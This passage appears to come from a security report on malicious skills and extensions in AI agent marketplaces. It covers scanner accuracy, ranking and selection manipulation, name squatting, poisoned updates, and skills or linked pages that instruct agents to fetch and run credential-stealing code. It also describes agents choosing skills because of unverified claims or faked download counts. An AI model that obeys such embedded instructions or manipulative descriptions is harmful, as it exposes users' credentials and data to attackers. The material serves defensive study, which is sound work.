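On a synthetic benchmark, SkillDetonate caught 97% of 450 malicious skills and raised false alarms on 2% of 150 harmless ones. The benchmark included disguised versions of the same skills, so the 600 examples were not independent. The researchers also tested it on 622 of the 703 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, and it caught 87%. They left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the harm on a single Linux machine. If all 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%.

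Most misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. This caution protects the agent's user, but it means the test can miss an instruction that a more obedient agent might follow later. The researchers propose training a special agent to follow every instruction in the sandbox. Other skills did nothing because they needed a server or account the test didn't provide, and a few ran out of time.

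A test takes about two and a half minutes, so testing 98,380 skills would take one machine roughly 174 days, or 100 machines less than two days, which a large marketplace could afford. A more serious limitation is that SkillDetonate monitors files, programs and network connections, so it would not detect a false malaria figure in an answer. Other harmful instructions cause actions that a sandbox can record, such as sending an email.

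In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sandbox adds to a language model's review. They gave the same review system different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills from MalSkillBench and two other public collections.

| Evidence given to the reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 68% | 35% |
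| Contents and pattern matches | 35% | 5% |
| Contents and sandbox record | 79% | 8% |
| All three | 85% | 8% |

The sandbox record improved both rates. Pattern matches helped the reviewer only when it also had the sandbox record. Without that record, they led it to label so few skills malicious that it missed two-thirds of the attacks. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the full system's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

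### Why one scanner gets very different scores

Researchers have run Cisco's Skill Scanner without a language model on several sets of skills. Its detection rate was by far the lowest in *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combined skills from 13 public sources.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, skills from three sources | 2.5% | 1.1% |
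| *MalSkillBench* | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *Cloak and Detonate*, synthetic skills without disguise | 64.0% | 2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| *Cloak and Detonate*, real skills without disguise | 98.6% | Not measured |

Some of the difference comes from the settings. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text and counted only severe findings, while Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert. But the scanner's rate also differed by more than 30 percentage points between the two sets of skills in *Cloak and Detonate*.

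Wang and colleagues showed the effect of the test set more directly with a simple program that learned to classify skills by their words. When the training and test skills came from the same mixture of sources, its false-alarm rate was 9.4%. On skills from sources absent from its training data, it still detected 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in particular collections and flagged unfamiliar ones. A marketplace should therefore measure false alarms on a random sample of its own skills before relying on a published rate.

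### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is then:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The next table applies SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate to counts from the marketplace review by Liu and colleagues and from Koi's first audit of ClawHub.

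| | Two large indexes | ClawHub during ClawHavoc |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills | 157 | 341 |
| True alarms | 137 | 297 |
| False alarms | 1,964 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6.5% | 86% |
| Malicious skills missed | 20 | 44 |

The same scanner looks nearly useless in one place and excellent in the other. At these rates, half of its alarms are correct when about 2.2% of skills are malicious.

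The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because its two rates come from different test sets, the 87% from real skills and the 2% from synthetic ones. The 2% is also based on only three false alarms among 150 skills. That result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate between 0.7% and 5.7%, so the share of correct alarms in the large indexes could be anywhere from 17% down to 2%.

The count of 157 malicious skills is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that their sandbox had not confirmed, and classified 93.2% of them as dormant malware that the 60-second runs had failed to trigger. If that rate held for the rest, the indexes contained about 4,000 malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 157. The share of correct alarms could then be far higher, but the sandbox would be unlikely to catch 87% of these skills, since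 it had already missed them.

A scanner whose alarms are right 6.5% of the time can still save reviewers work. They would read 2,101 skills instead of 98,380 and find 137 of the 157 malicious ones. At 15 minutes per skill, this would take about 525 hours instead of 24,600. Automatic blocking would be much harder to defend, since it would remove about 14 harmless skills for every malicious one. A scanner with the same detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% for even half of its alarms in these indexes to be right.

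Zhao and colleagues ran their program-analysis scanner on 66,157 skills collected from ClawHub in April 2026, and it raised 2,473 alarms. After sandbox tests and manual review, they confirmed 627 skills as malicious, or 25% of the alarms. Two accounts had published 552 of the 627, and one of those accounts was hightower6eu, the main uploader in ClawHavoc. Excluding those 552, only 75 of the remaining 1,921 alarms were correct, or about 4%.

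The scan also produced at most 1,846 false alarms, far fewer than the nearly 16,000 that the laboratory test's 24% rate would suggest. The popular skills in the laboratory test probably do more things that look risky than the average skill. Nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills that the scanner passed, so its detection rate on ClawHub is unknown.

### Why intent is hard to judge from text

A skill for deploying websites and a skill for stealing credentials can both include a step that reads the access key in the project's settings file and uses it to sign in to a given server. The server belongs to the user's hosting company in the first skill and to the attacker in the second.

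Scanners have trouble distinguishing an honest deployment skill from a malicious one when both send a key to a server. Pattern matching finds a key and an address in both. Program analysis finds sensitive data going to the network in both, and a sandbox records each skill reading the key and sending it. A language model can check whether this step suits the stated purpose, but deployment requires a key, so both skills can look appropriate. The difference is who controls the server, and the skill's folder may not contain that information. A list of approved addresses helps with large hosting companies, but it would flag an honest small one.

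*MalSkillBench* concludes that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on whether its advertised task justifies its actions. This test would catch an upload in the CSV skill but is much less useful when the advertised task needs wide powers. A reviewer then needs other evidence, such as the publisher's history, who owns the address or the rest of the source repository. *Context Matters* (2026) argues for including the repository after comparing marketplace scanners that often disagreed. Two scanners agreed in flagging 1,629 skills, but three agreed on only 540.

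Malware scanners for ordinary code have the same problem, but less severely. A backup program and a program that steals data may both read a user's documents and send them to a remote server, and a clean-up script may delete files with the same command as a destructive attack. But code specifies its operations exactly, so an analyst can often trace which file goes to which address. Attackers also reuse malicious programs, so scanners can recognise copies. This is how VirusTotal could detect 99.3% of the real skills in MalSkillBench that delivered malware, but it caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials by other means.

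An attacker can easily reword an instruction without changing its meaning, so a list of known bad sentences soon becomes useless. Some instructions also involve no suspicious action. A shopping skill's SKILL.md could contain the same instruction to always recommend one brand whether its author honestly prefers that brand, is taking an undisclosed payment or is trying to steer users to a fraudulent seller.

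## Search and selection: how an extension gets chosen

A malicious skill that gets past a marketplace's scanners does no harm until somebody installs it. On a marketplace as large as ClawHub, the skill first has to rank well in search results, and an agent may then have to pick it over others that do the same job. The ranking and the agent's choice both depend heavily on text that the skill's author wrote.

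### How ClawHub ranks its results

Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The registry computes a vector for each skill in advance and compares it with the vector of the user's query.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, use a ClawHub-style score with three parts:

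score = word match + vector similarity + 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

The blog post *SDO* gives the search-ranking weights in ClawHub's source code as of March 2026. Vector similarity contributes between 0 and about 1 to a skill's score. A query that exactly matches the skill's slug, the short name in its web address, adds 1.4. The popularity score grows with the logarithm of downloads, so 100 downloads add 0.37 and 10,000 add only 0.74.

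Suppose a user searches for "csv summary" and two skills compete. The similarity values here are invented.

| | csv-summary, new | table-helper, popular |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 0 | 10,000 |
| Word match | 1.40 | 0 |
| Vector similarity | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Popularity | 0 | 0.74 |
| Score | 1.95 | 1.34 |

The popular skill would need about 21 million downloads to rank equally. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* confirms that relevance outweighs popularity, and advises publishers to put the words people search for in a skill's name, summary and tags. This gives new skills a chance to be found, whether they are good or malicious.

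Popularity matters more when competing skills have similar names and descriptions, because they then score nearly the same on the other two parts. The first few downloads count the most. Going from 0 to 10 downloads adds 0.19, about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

### Altering a skill to rank higher

Saha and colleagues took 100 real skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They added a short text to each SKILL.md, about 1% of the average file's length, and changed nothing else. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered copy scored higher than the original in 86% of pairs. Ranked against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% for random placement, and the top three in 56%, compared with about 15%.

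The attack's success depends on the embedding model. When the researchers tuned the added text to two open models instead of OpenAI's, the same method won only 53% and 45% of pairs. But according to *SDO*, ClawHub uses the OpenAI model.

These results are based on vector similarity alone. Under the full ClawHub-style score, altered skills won 74% of comparisons when the researchers credited them with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. In a test based on the 50 newest skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later. The genuine skills had probably collected their first few downloads by then.

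A replica of a ranking function can miss steps in the real search. *SDO* reports that ClawHub embedded only the first 12,000 characters of a skill's text, so an addition at the end of a long file might have had no effect. The real search also changes. Zhang, in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, describes losing ten of twelve first places overnight in March 2026, after ClawHub began looking for an exact slug first and scanning fewer other candidates. Zhang republished the skills with new version numbers and regained all twelve first places the same morning. The percentages from Saha and colleagues therefore apply to one version of one formula, though any ranking based on the author's own text has the same basic weakness.

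### When the description steers the agent

In an ordinary package registry, the description only helps a programmer decide what to install. An agent also relies on a skill's description after installation, to decide whether to use the skill for each request. An advertising claim in the description can therefore influence both the person who installs the skill and the agent that later selects it.

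Saha and colleagues tested the agent's choice separately. They added one sentence to each skill's description, claiming that the skill was superior, up to date or trustworthy, or telling the agent to prefer it. The agent then had to choose between the original and the altered copy, which did the same thing. Each of four models made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills with four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill. All four favoured the altered copy, picking it 77.6% of the time on average, against the 50% expected from chance.

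The published examples also add "-pro" to the altered copy's name, which may explain some of the preference. A control with the new name and the old description would have separated the two effects. Real agents choose among more than two skills, and those skills are rarely identical. Even so, the models acted on the claims without evidence for any of them.

Overt claims are fairly easy to ban. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, studied a less obvious method, in which an attacker publishes a skill and a reusable prompt worded to suit it. Neither contains an instruction to choose the skill. Across eight models, the share of requests that went to the attacker's skill rose from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers blocked this material in 2.9% of judgments, compared with 91.4% for material that openly steered the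 choice. The attack works only if a user has installed the skill and then reuses the attacker's prompt, so it has a narrower reach than a changed description.

Rules against this kind of manipulation are hard to write because honest authors do something similar. *SDO* advises them to describe their skills in the words that users will type. A registry can prohibit orders to the agent and claims that nobody can check, such as being "trusted by all agents". It could also write its own neutral description of each skill, but would have to base it on the author's text.

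### Download counts as evidence of trust

Few people can judge a skill's contents, so many rely on how often others have downloaded it. Download counts are easy to fake if the registry doesn't protect them. In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised his test skill's count on ClawHub above 4,000 by sending repeated requests, which nothing limited.

ClawHub's code later included limits, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that anyone could bypass them by calling an internal function that raised the download counter without any checks. The security firm published a working Outlook skill that also reported each user's name and domain to Silverfort, then requested more than 20,000 downloads for it. The skill rose to first place in its category, and people and agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent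 to find a skill for managing email and calendars, the agent chose this one and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub fixed the fault within 24 hours of Silverfort's report in March.

Although downloads have a small weight in the formula, 20,000 of them add 0.79. That can't overcome an exact name match, but it can easily decide between several Outlook skills with similar descriptions. People also see the raw download count, not its logarithm.

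Genuine popularity is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that a malicious ClawHub skill was downloaded over 5,000 times in less than three weeks. In late March, according to the software company Rotifer, 17 of the 50 most downloaded skills carried a "Suspicious" flag, and ClawHub had withdrawn the most popular one from download, though a flag doesn't prove that a skill is malicious.

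### Look-alike and invented names

Snyk has observed typosquatting among agent skills, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular name. Some of the ClawHavoc uploads used such names. A publisher's name can also mislead. On ClawHub, a plugin called @openclaw/security-gate appears to come from OpenClaw. In June 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the security firm Manifold had found 23 plugins under the @openclaw and @clawhub prefixes that belonged to unrelated accounts. Manifold reviewed all 23 and found no malicious code. ClawHub had a rule against using prefixes this way, but according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, it had not reserved them for every package already published. HEAL Security reports that ClawHub unlisted all 23 plugins by 19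 June.

Language models create another kind of misleading name when they refer to software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that frontier models of 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Even the model with the lowest rate invented 605 different names. Other people had already registered some of the invented names, and at least one of the registered packages contained malware.

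Skills can turn one such mistake into a lasting instruction. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding 237 GitHub repositories that told agents to install react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, traced the name to a single commit of 47 AI-written skills. The model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and developers then copied the skills without trying the command. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could. The package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills.

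Models catch some false package names. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), researchers asked a local coding model to use ten fabricated packages, and it used only one under the requested name. In six cases it substituted real packages, but in the other three it chose a similar name that was also invented or suspect. A model that questions a false name from a user may still trust one that it made up or read in an installed skill.

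The problem extends beyond packages. Callahan reports that in July 2026 researchers disclosed HalluSquatting, an attack that exploits models' tendency to repeatedly invent the same false name for a repository or plugin. Some real names also become available when their owners leave. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites Holzbauer and colleagues, who counted 121 marketplace skills that pointed to abandoned repositories anyone could claim.

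### Unclaimed names on Open VSX

Microsoft's licence bars Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity from its extension marketplace, so they rely on Open VSX. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* (January 2026) explains that the three editors had inherited Visual Studio Code's list of recommended extensions, some of which did not exist on Open VSX. A user with the PostgreSQL database installed would see a recommendation for a PostgreSQL extension whose name anyone could register.

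Koi claimed six of these names and uploaded extensions that did nothing, had no icon and were labeled as placeholders. Over 1,000 developers installed them anyway.

Cursor fixed the problem on 1 December 2025, a week after Koi reported it. Google twice closed the report without action, then accepted it on 26 November. A month later, Google removed 13 recommendations, and it marked the issue as fixed on 1 January. Koi never received a reply from Windsurf. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* lists Windsurf among the companies that released fixes, but gives no date or details.

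After the recommendations were corrected, impostors could still claim other extension names on Open VSX. When users move to one of these editors and import their old extensions, the editor downloads each one again from Open VSX by name. In July 2026 the security firm Pluto Security found that throwaway accounts had claimed 150 popular names there. The real extensions together had over 46 million installations on Microsoft's marketplace. One impostor showed 1.5 million downloads after 16 days, more than the real extension had received in years. None of the 150 impostors contained a malicious payload, and Open VSX removed them after Pluto's report.

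In the forum thread *Flawed extension scanning*, a Cursor user describes how the import feature installed an extension, published under a claimed name, that sent data to an outside website. Open VSX removed the extension after hundreds of installations.

Open VSX marked the 150 impostors as coming from unverified publishers, but the full warning appeared only on its website. Pluto found that Cursor and Windsurf displayed no warning during an import. When a user installed an impostor by hand, the editors showed a prompt about whether to trust the publisher, but it gave the stolen name instead of the account that had uploaded the file.

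### Possible remedies

Registries can reserve names for their rightful owners. OpenClaw's *Publishing* states that ClawHub rejects a plugin if its prefix doesn't match the publisher's account, and OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lets owners dispute a name with evidence such as a repository's history or control of a domain. This works against exact impersonation if the registry also checks older packages. It doesn't stop someone from registering a misspelled name, or a name that a model has just invented, which has no owner to reserve it for. Open VSX could also reserve the names of popular Microsoft-marketplace extensions until their publishers claim them.

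For a reserved name to help, whoever chooses the extension also has to see it. The sample search response in OpenClaw's *HTTP API* gives each skill's score, slug, display name, summary and version, but not its owner. An agent that relies on those fields alone can't tell an official skill from an imitation.

Domain verification ties a name to a domain the publisher has shown it controls. The official MCP Registry, still in preview, requires it for names based on a web domain, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. To publish under com.example, a publisher must add a record to example.com's domain settings or put a file on that website. Names based on GitHub accounts require a GitHub login, and only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. This would have stopped the false @openclaw plugins. However, an attacker can still buy a similar-looking domain and pass verification.

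Ranking by verified use would make popularity harder to fake. *internal/postgres*, a change to the package search for the Go programming language, ranks results partly by how many other packages import them, because ranking by meaning alone had let obscure packages crowd out well-known ones. Unlike download counts, imports can be checked in other people's public code. Skills have no standard way to declare dependencies, so a registry would have to count something else, such as installations by established accounts. ClawHub's "trending" list already uses reported installations over the past seven days.

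Giving popularity more weight would hold back new malicious skills, but it would also hold back good new ones and increase the reward for faking popularity. Salesforce's *How Does AgentExchange Search Work?* describes a compromise in which a trust score counts for less than keywords and meaning. For skills, it seems safer to leave the ranking open to new ones and restrict what an agent may install without asking.

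Human confirmation would have interrupted the silent imports and the automatic installation of react-codeshift. But the developers who installed Koi's placeholders had all clicked a button, so a prompt that only repeats a familiar name will stop few people. The prompt should show which account uploaded the package, when that account first published it, and whether the name came from the user, a skill or the model itself. The agent's own software should fetch the registry data and display all three facts, because a model misled by a false description may repeat it in the approval request.

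## Updates and content fetched after review

An extension can change after a user has approved it. Its publisher may release a new version, somebody may rewrite a web page that its instructions refer to, or a remote server may change its tool descriptions. Reviewers and scanners check an extension as it is when they receive it, so later changes can reach the agent without another check.

### Three ways an approved extension changes

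An automatic update replaces the files on the user's machine. The version number normally goes up, and the hash and signature change with it.

When a skill links to a web page, the instructions the agent reads can change even if the installed files don't. Suppose the csv-summary skill told the agent to follow a formatting guide on a web page. Whoever controls that page could rewrite the guide after the skill had been reviewed. The skill's version number, hash and signature would stay the same, so every check on them would still pass.

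A remote MCP server puts no files on the user's machine, so the client has no package to hash. The server sends its tool descriptions each time an agent connects, and the operator can change them at any time without changing the version number the server reports. The client could, however, hash the descriptions and compare them at the next connection.

| What changes | Version number | Hash of the installed files | Signature |
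|---|---|---|---|
| A new version installs itself | Normally changes | Changes | New, and usually valid |
| A linked page | Stays the same | Stays the same | The old one remains valid |
| A remote server's tool descriptions | Changes only if the operator chooses | No files to hash | Usually none |

### Nx Console: a bad update in 18 minutes

Nx Console is a Visual Studio Code extension for the build tool Nx, and it can also connect the editor's agent to Nx's tools. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published version 18.95.0 with code that stole credentials as soon as the extension started. The code looked for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials, SSH keys and the contents of any open session of the 1Password command-line tool.

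*Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) traces the attack to 11 May, a week earlier, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An Nx contributor working on a project outside Nx ran a routine install command 77 minutes later and downloaded one of the malicious versions. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token and began using it within 74 seconds. Nx Console let any core contributor publish a release without a second person's approval, so the attacker could later publish as that contributor. Nx already required a second person's approval for its main product and has since extended the rule to Nx Console.

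The malicious version appeared on the Visual Studio Marketplace at 12:30 UTC. At 12:36, a maintainer who was not expecting a new release received the marketplace's routine notice of one. The maintainer withdrew the version at 12:47, and the marketplace registered the withdrawal a minute later. On Open VSX, which doesn't send publishers such notices, the version was available from 12:33 to 13:09.

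The official vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), confirms the figures of 18 and 36 minutes. StepSecurity repeats the original advisory's figure of 11 minutes, but that matches the time from the maintainer's email to the withdrawal. The OSV record dates the release to 19 May, whereas Nx's timeline and GitHub's statement give 18 May.

It is unclear how many people received the update. Microsoft counted 28 installations, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's own data showed that the malicious version started about 6,000 times. One user can start an extension several times, but Hsu also suspects that Microsoft's count leaves out updates. That would explain much of the gap, because existing users with automatic updates on would have received the malicious version without doing anything. Nx told everyone who had automatic updates on during the attack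 to assume that their machine was compromised.

One of those machines belonged to a GitHub employee. Wales (2026) announced in *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* that GitHub had detected the intrusion the same day and traced it to a poisoned extension, but did not name the extension. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), in *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories*, identified it as Nx Console 18.95.0 and put the theft at about 3,800 internal repositories. That number came from the attacker, and GitHub called it "directionally consistent" with its investigation. At that point, GitHub had found no sign of harm to customers' own repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations.

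### Extensions that start out harmless

The Nx attacker took over a trusted product, but other attackers publish a useful product of their own and make it harmful after people have installed it.

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. It copied the name of Postmark's official MCP server, but Postmark was not involved. In September 2025 Koi reported that the first 15 versions had worked as expected, but that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to the package's developer. Koi put downloads at about 1,500 a week. The version number and hash both changed, so anyone who had fixed the installation at 1.0.15 kept a harmless copy. Users whose settings named the package without a version could receive 1.0.16 the next time the server started.

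Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a more patient attacker on skills.sh. Using the name Karli, the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai on 2 July 2026 and copied in the source code of the AI tool Paperclip, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installations.

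On 11 July Karli added a malicious setup guide in seven places. It told agents to download code from Karli's server, run it and delete it. The code searched for more than 100 kinds of credential file. The guide also called Karli's copy of Paperclip the only supported source and warned agents against the genuine npm package. That day the skills were eighth on the site's trending list, with 46,600 installations across six of them.

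The main skill files described ordinary tasks and contained no harmful command. They sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, and some did so through another skill. Progressive disclosure is intended to save space in the model's context, but here it also meant that someone who read only one SKILL.md would have found nothing wrong.

Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, when their combined install count had passed 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub removed them the next day, within 12 hours of Zenity's report, though copies could remain on users' machines. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells agent security, but Zenity itself warns against reading that count as the number of victims.

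There are several reasons for that warning. Skills.sh counts installations, so each time a person installs a skill on another machine or a build system reinstalls it overnight, the count rises. Zenity also added together the counts for related skills. Several of those counts were close to 300,000, as one would expect if people usually installed the whole family at once. In that case, 1.7 million would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the family, by an unknown number of people. Some of them also installed the skills before 11 July and received clean files, which would have become harmful only with a later update. And an installed skill did nothing until an agent opened the setup guide and followed its instructions.

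### The AIR demonstration: a link that changed after the scan

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested what happens when the files never change. The Hacker News (2026) describes a skill called brand-landingpage, which AIR built to design web pages with Stitch, a Google tool. AIR proceeded as follows:

1. It put no installation steps in the skill and told the agent to follow the documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that address, which has no connection with Google.
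2. It made the address lead to Google's genuine documentation.
3. It submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill could then display the whole collection's stars as its own.
4. It ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that skills.sh uses. All of them passed it.
5. It advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.
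6. Once people had installed the skill, it replaced the page behind the link with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the file, which was still on GitHub in September. The file instructs the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", to install the tool if it is missing, and to spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author could write the same steps for a new and fast-changing tool. Only the address of the documentation is wrong, and few people know the correct address of Google's documentation from memory.

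AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It based this count on the email addresses that the script sent back, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed it. The Hacker News and Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, both attribute the number to AIR, which had a commercial interest because it was about to launch a managed skill marketplace. The method is better supported, since Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and the scanners examine only the files they are given. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's scanner, Cisco's scanner and the three on skills.sh.

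A link in a skill can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes web addresses that programmers had used in examples as stand-ins for real ones. The security firm Manifold found such addresses in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills, and they now sent some visitors to scams. An agent has little reason to open an example address, so the direct harm may be small. But the skills' files had not changed, so scanning them again would have given the same result as before.

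### New descriptions from a remote server

The operator of a remote MCP server could reproduce the postmark-mcp attack without releasing any software. The operator would add a sentence to the email tool's description telling the agent to blind-copy a certain address on every message. The agent would read this the next time it connected and fill in the extra field itself. The user would still see the same server under the same name.

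The protocol allows a server to change its list of tools. The server can notify the client of the change, and the client then requests the new list. This is useful when, for example, a user logs in and gains access to more tools. The versions of the protocol published in 2025 do not require the client to show the user what changed or to ask for approval again.

### Pinning

Users can pin an extension to a version number or to a hash. A hash is the stronger choice because it identifies the contents themselves, while a version number is a label that is reliable only if the registry never attaches it to different files. After the May attack, Nx replaced references such as "v6" in its build scripts with exact commit hashes, because a repository's owner can move a label to other code but can't make different code match the same commit hash.

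Pinning a skill to a commit would have kept the clean Paperclip files on the machine of anyone who installed them before 11 July. Pinning also protects against a change of owner. CraftedSignal describes marketplaces that keep using a skill's old GitHub address after the owner renames the account, even though someone else can then claim the old name. A study found 121 skills that depended on only seven such repositories, and the most popular had over 2,000 downloads. Anyone who claimed an old name could publish new files under it, but those files would not match a pinned commit.

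Pinning preserves the flaws in the chosen version, so someone has to follow new releases and decide when to update. It also doesn't protect people who first install a skill after it has turned harmful, because they pin the harmful version. A pin covers the text of a link but not the page it points to, so AIR's skill would have worked on a pinned installation too.

### Cooldowns

Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) explains why GitHub added a cooldown to Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's packages. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions stayed available for about two hours, long enough for an automatic tool to propose them. By default, Dependabot now waits at least three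 days after a release before proposing it. A review of 21 well-known attacks had found that somebody usually caught the malicious version within hours.

Visual Studio Code adopted a shorter wait soon after the Nx attack. According to DCOD's *Attaques supply chain* (2026), the editor delays automatic extension updates for two hours, shows the reason for the delay and lets users install immediately. It exempts some long-trusted publishers. The delay would have lasted well beyond both Nx windows, but an exemption for Nx could have removed that protection because the attacker published under Nx's genuine name.

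Waiting 24 hours before installing anything new protects a team from some malicious updates but not others. Suppose a team follows this rule. On 18 May, its code editor detects Nx Console 18.95.0 at 12:30 and schedules the update for the next day. The version is gone by 12:48, so the team never receives it. The team applies the same rule to skills. The Paperclip setup guide changes on 11 July, and the team installs the malicious text on 12 July, three weeks before anyone removes it. When an attacker rewrites a web page that another skill relies on, the wait never begins, because no new version of the skill appears. The rule also delays fixes, so if a publisher patches a flaw that criminals are already using, the team remains exposed for another day.

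Here is how different waits would have done against actual cases, counting from the release of the harmful version to its withdrawal or public disclosure:

| Case | Time until withdrawal or disclosure | 2 hours | 24 hours | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, Visual Studio Marketplace | 18 minutes | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Nx Console, Open VSX | 36 minutes | Enough | Enough | Enough |
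| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | Uncertain | Enough | Enough |
| TanStack packages | About 5 hours | Too short | Enough | Enough |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | About 31 hours | Too short | Too short | Probably enough |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About a week | Too short | Too short | Too short |
| Paperclip skills | 22 days | Too short | Too short | Too short |
| AIR's linked page | No new version | No effect | No effect | No effect |

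How long users wait before installing a new release matters less than whether anyone inspects it in the meantime. In July 2026, Karli also put the credential stealer into two Python packages. Outside researchers and an Amazon scanning service caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skills lasted 22 days. People and programs watch new releases on Python's package registry around the clock, so a day's wait is enough there. Far fewer were watching skills, so the same wait would mostly have postponed the infection.

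In the Nx case a maintainer noticed the release from an email, and in the Python cases researchers found the malware by examining new packages. Neither discovery required ordinary users to install anything, which weakens the common objection that cooldowns only delay an attack because, if everyone waits, no victim will raise the alarm. The objection is stronger for skills, where discovery may depend on a user noticing what an agent did.

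Help Net Security quotes Carlin Cherry, who works on Dependabot at GitHub, as warning that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. This is too pessimistic about build systems in at least one case. The TanStack attackers published through the project's own build process, with valid provenance attestations, but the public warning came about five hours later, soon enough for a cooldown to help. Hsu considers a cooldown the only defence that TanStack's users had.

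The Nx contributor's project had configured pnpm, a package installer, to refuse any package version less than seven days old. But the project also pinned pnpm itself to version 10.14, which did not support the setting and ignored it without a warning. The malicious package was 77 minutes old, so even a two-hour limit would have blocked it if enforced. Hsu advises teams to use pnpm 10.16 or later and to make the build fail if the installed version is older.

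Exemptions from the waiting period can reduce the delay to urgent fixes. Dependabot proposes a security update as soon as an advisory reports a flaw in a package the project uses. The advisory, rather than the publisher's release notes, triggers the update, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a release urgent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that high-security environments turn off automatic updates for editor extensions and allow only approved tools. That makes sense where someone has the job of reviewing updates, but elsewhere it will leave many people on old versions with known flaws.

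A cooldown normally doesn't protect against a file replaced under an existing version number, as could happen in the attack on Cursor's cache, because the client calculates a version's age from its publication date. If version 2.0 came out last month and an intruder swaps its contents today, the client treats it as a month old and installs it at once. Someone who had already recorded the hash of version 2.0 would detect the change, and so would a client that checks the original registry's signature. A registry could also prevent this by restarting the cooldown whenever the hash of a listed version changes, unless the intruder also controls the record of dates.

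### Keeping instructions from changing behind a link

A marketplace could ban skills that take instructions from outside pages. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch external pages are risky because the content can change after review. A total ban would be hard to apply, since many skills help agents use services whose documentation changes every month, and it would also exclude the legitimate version of AIR's skill.

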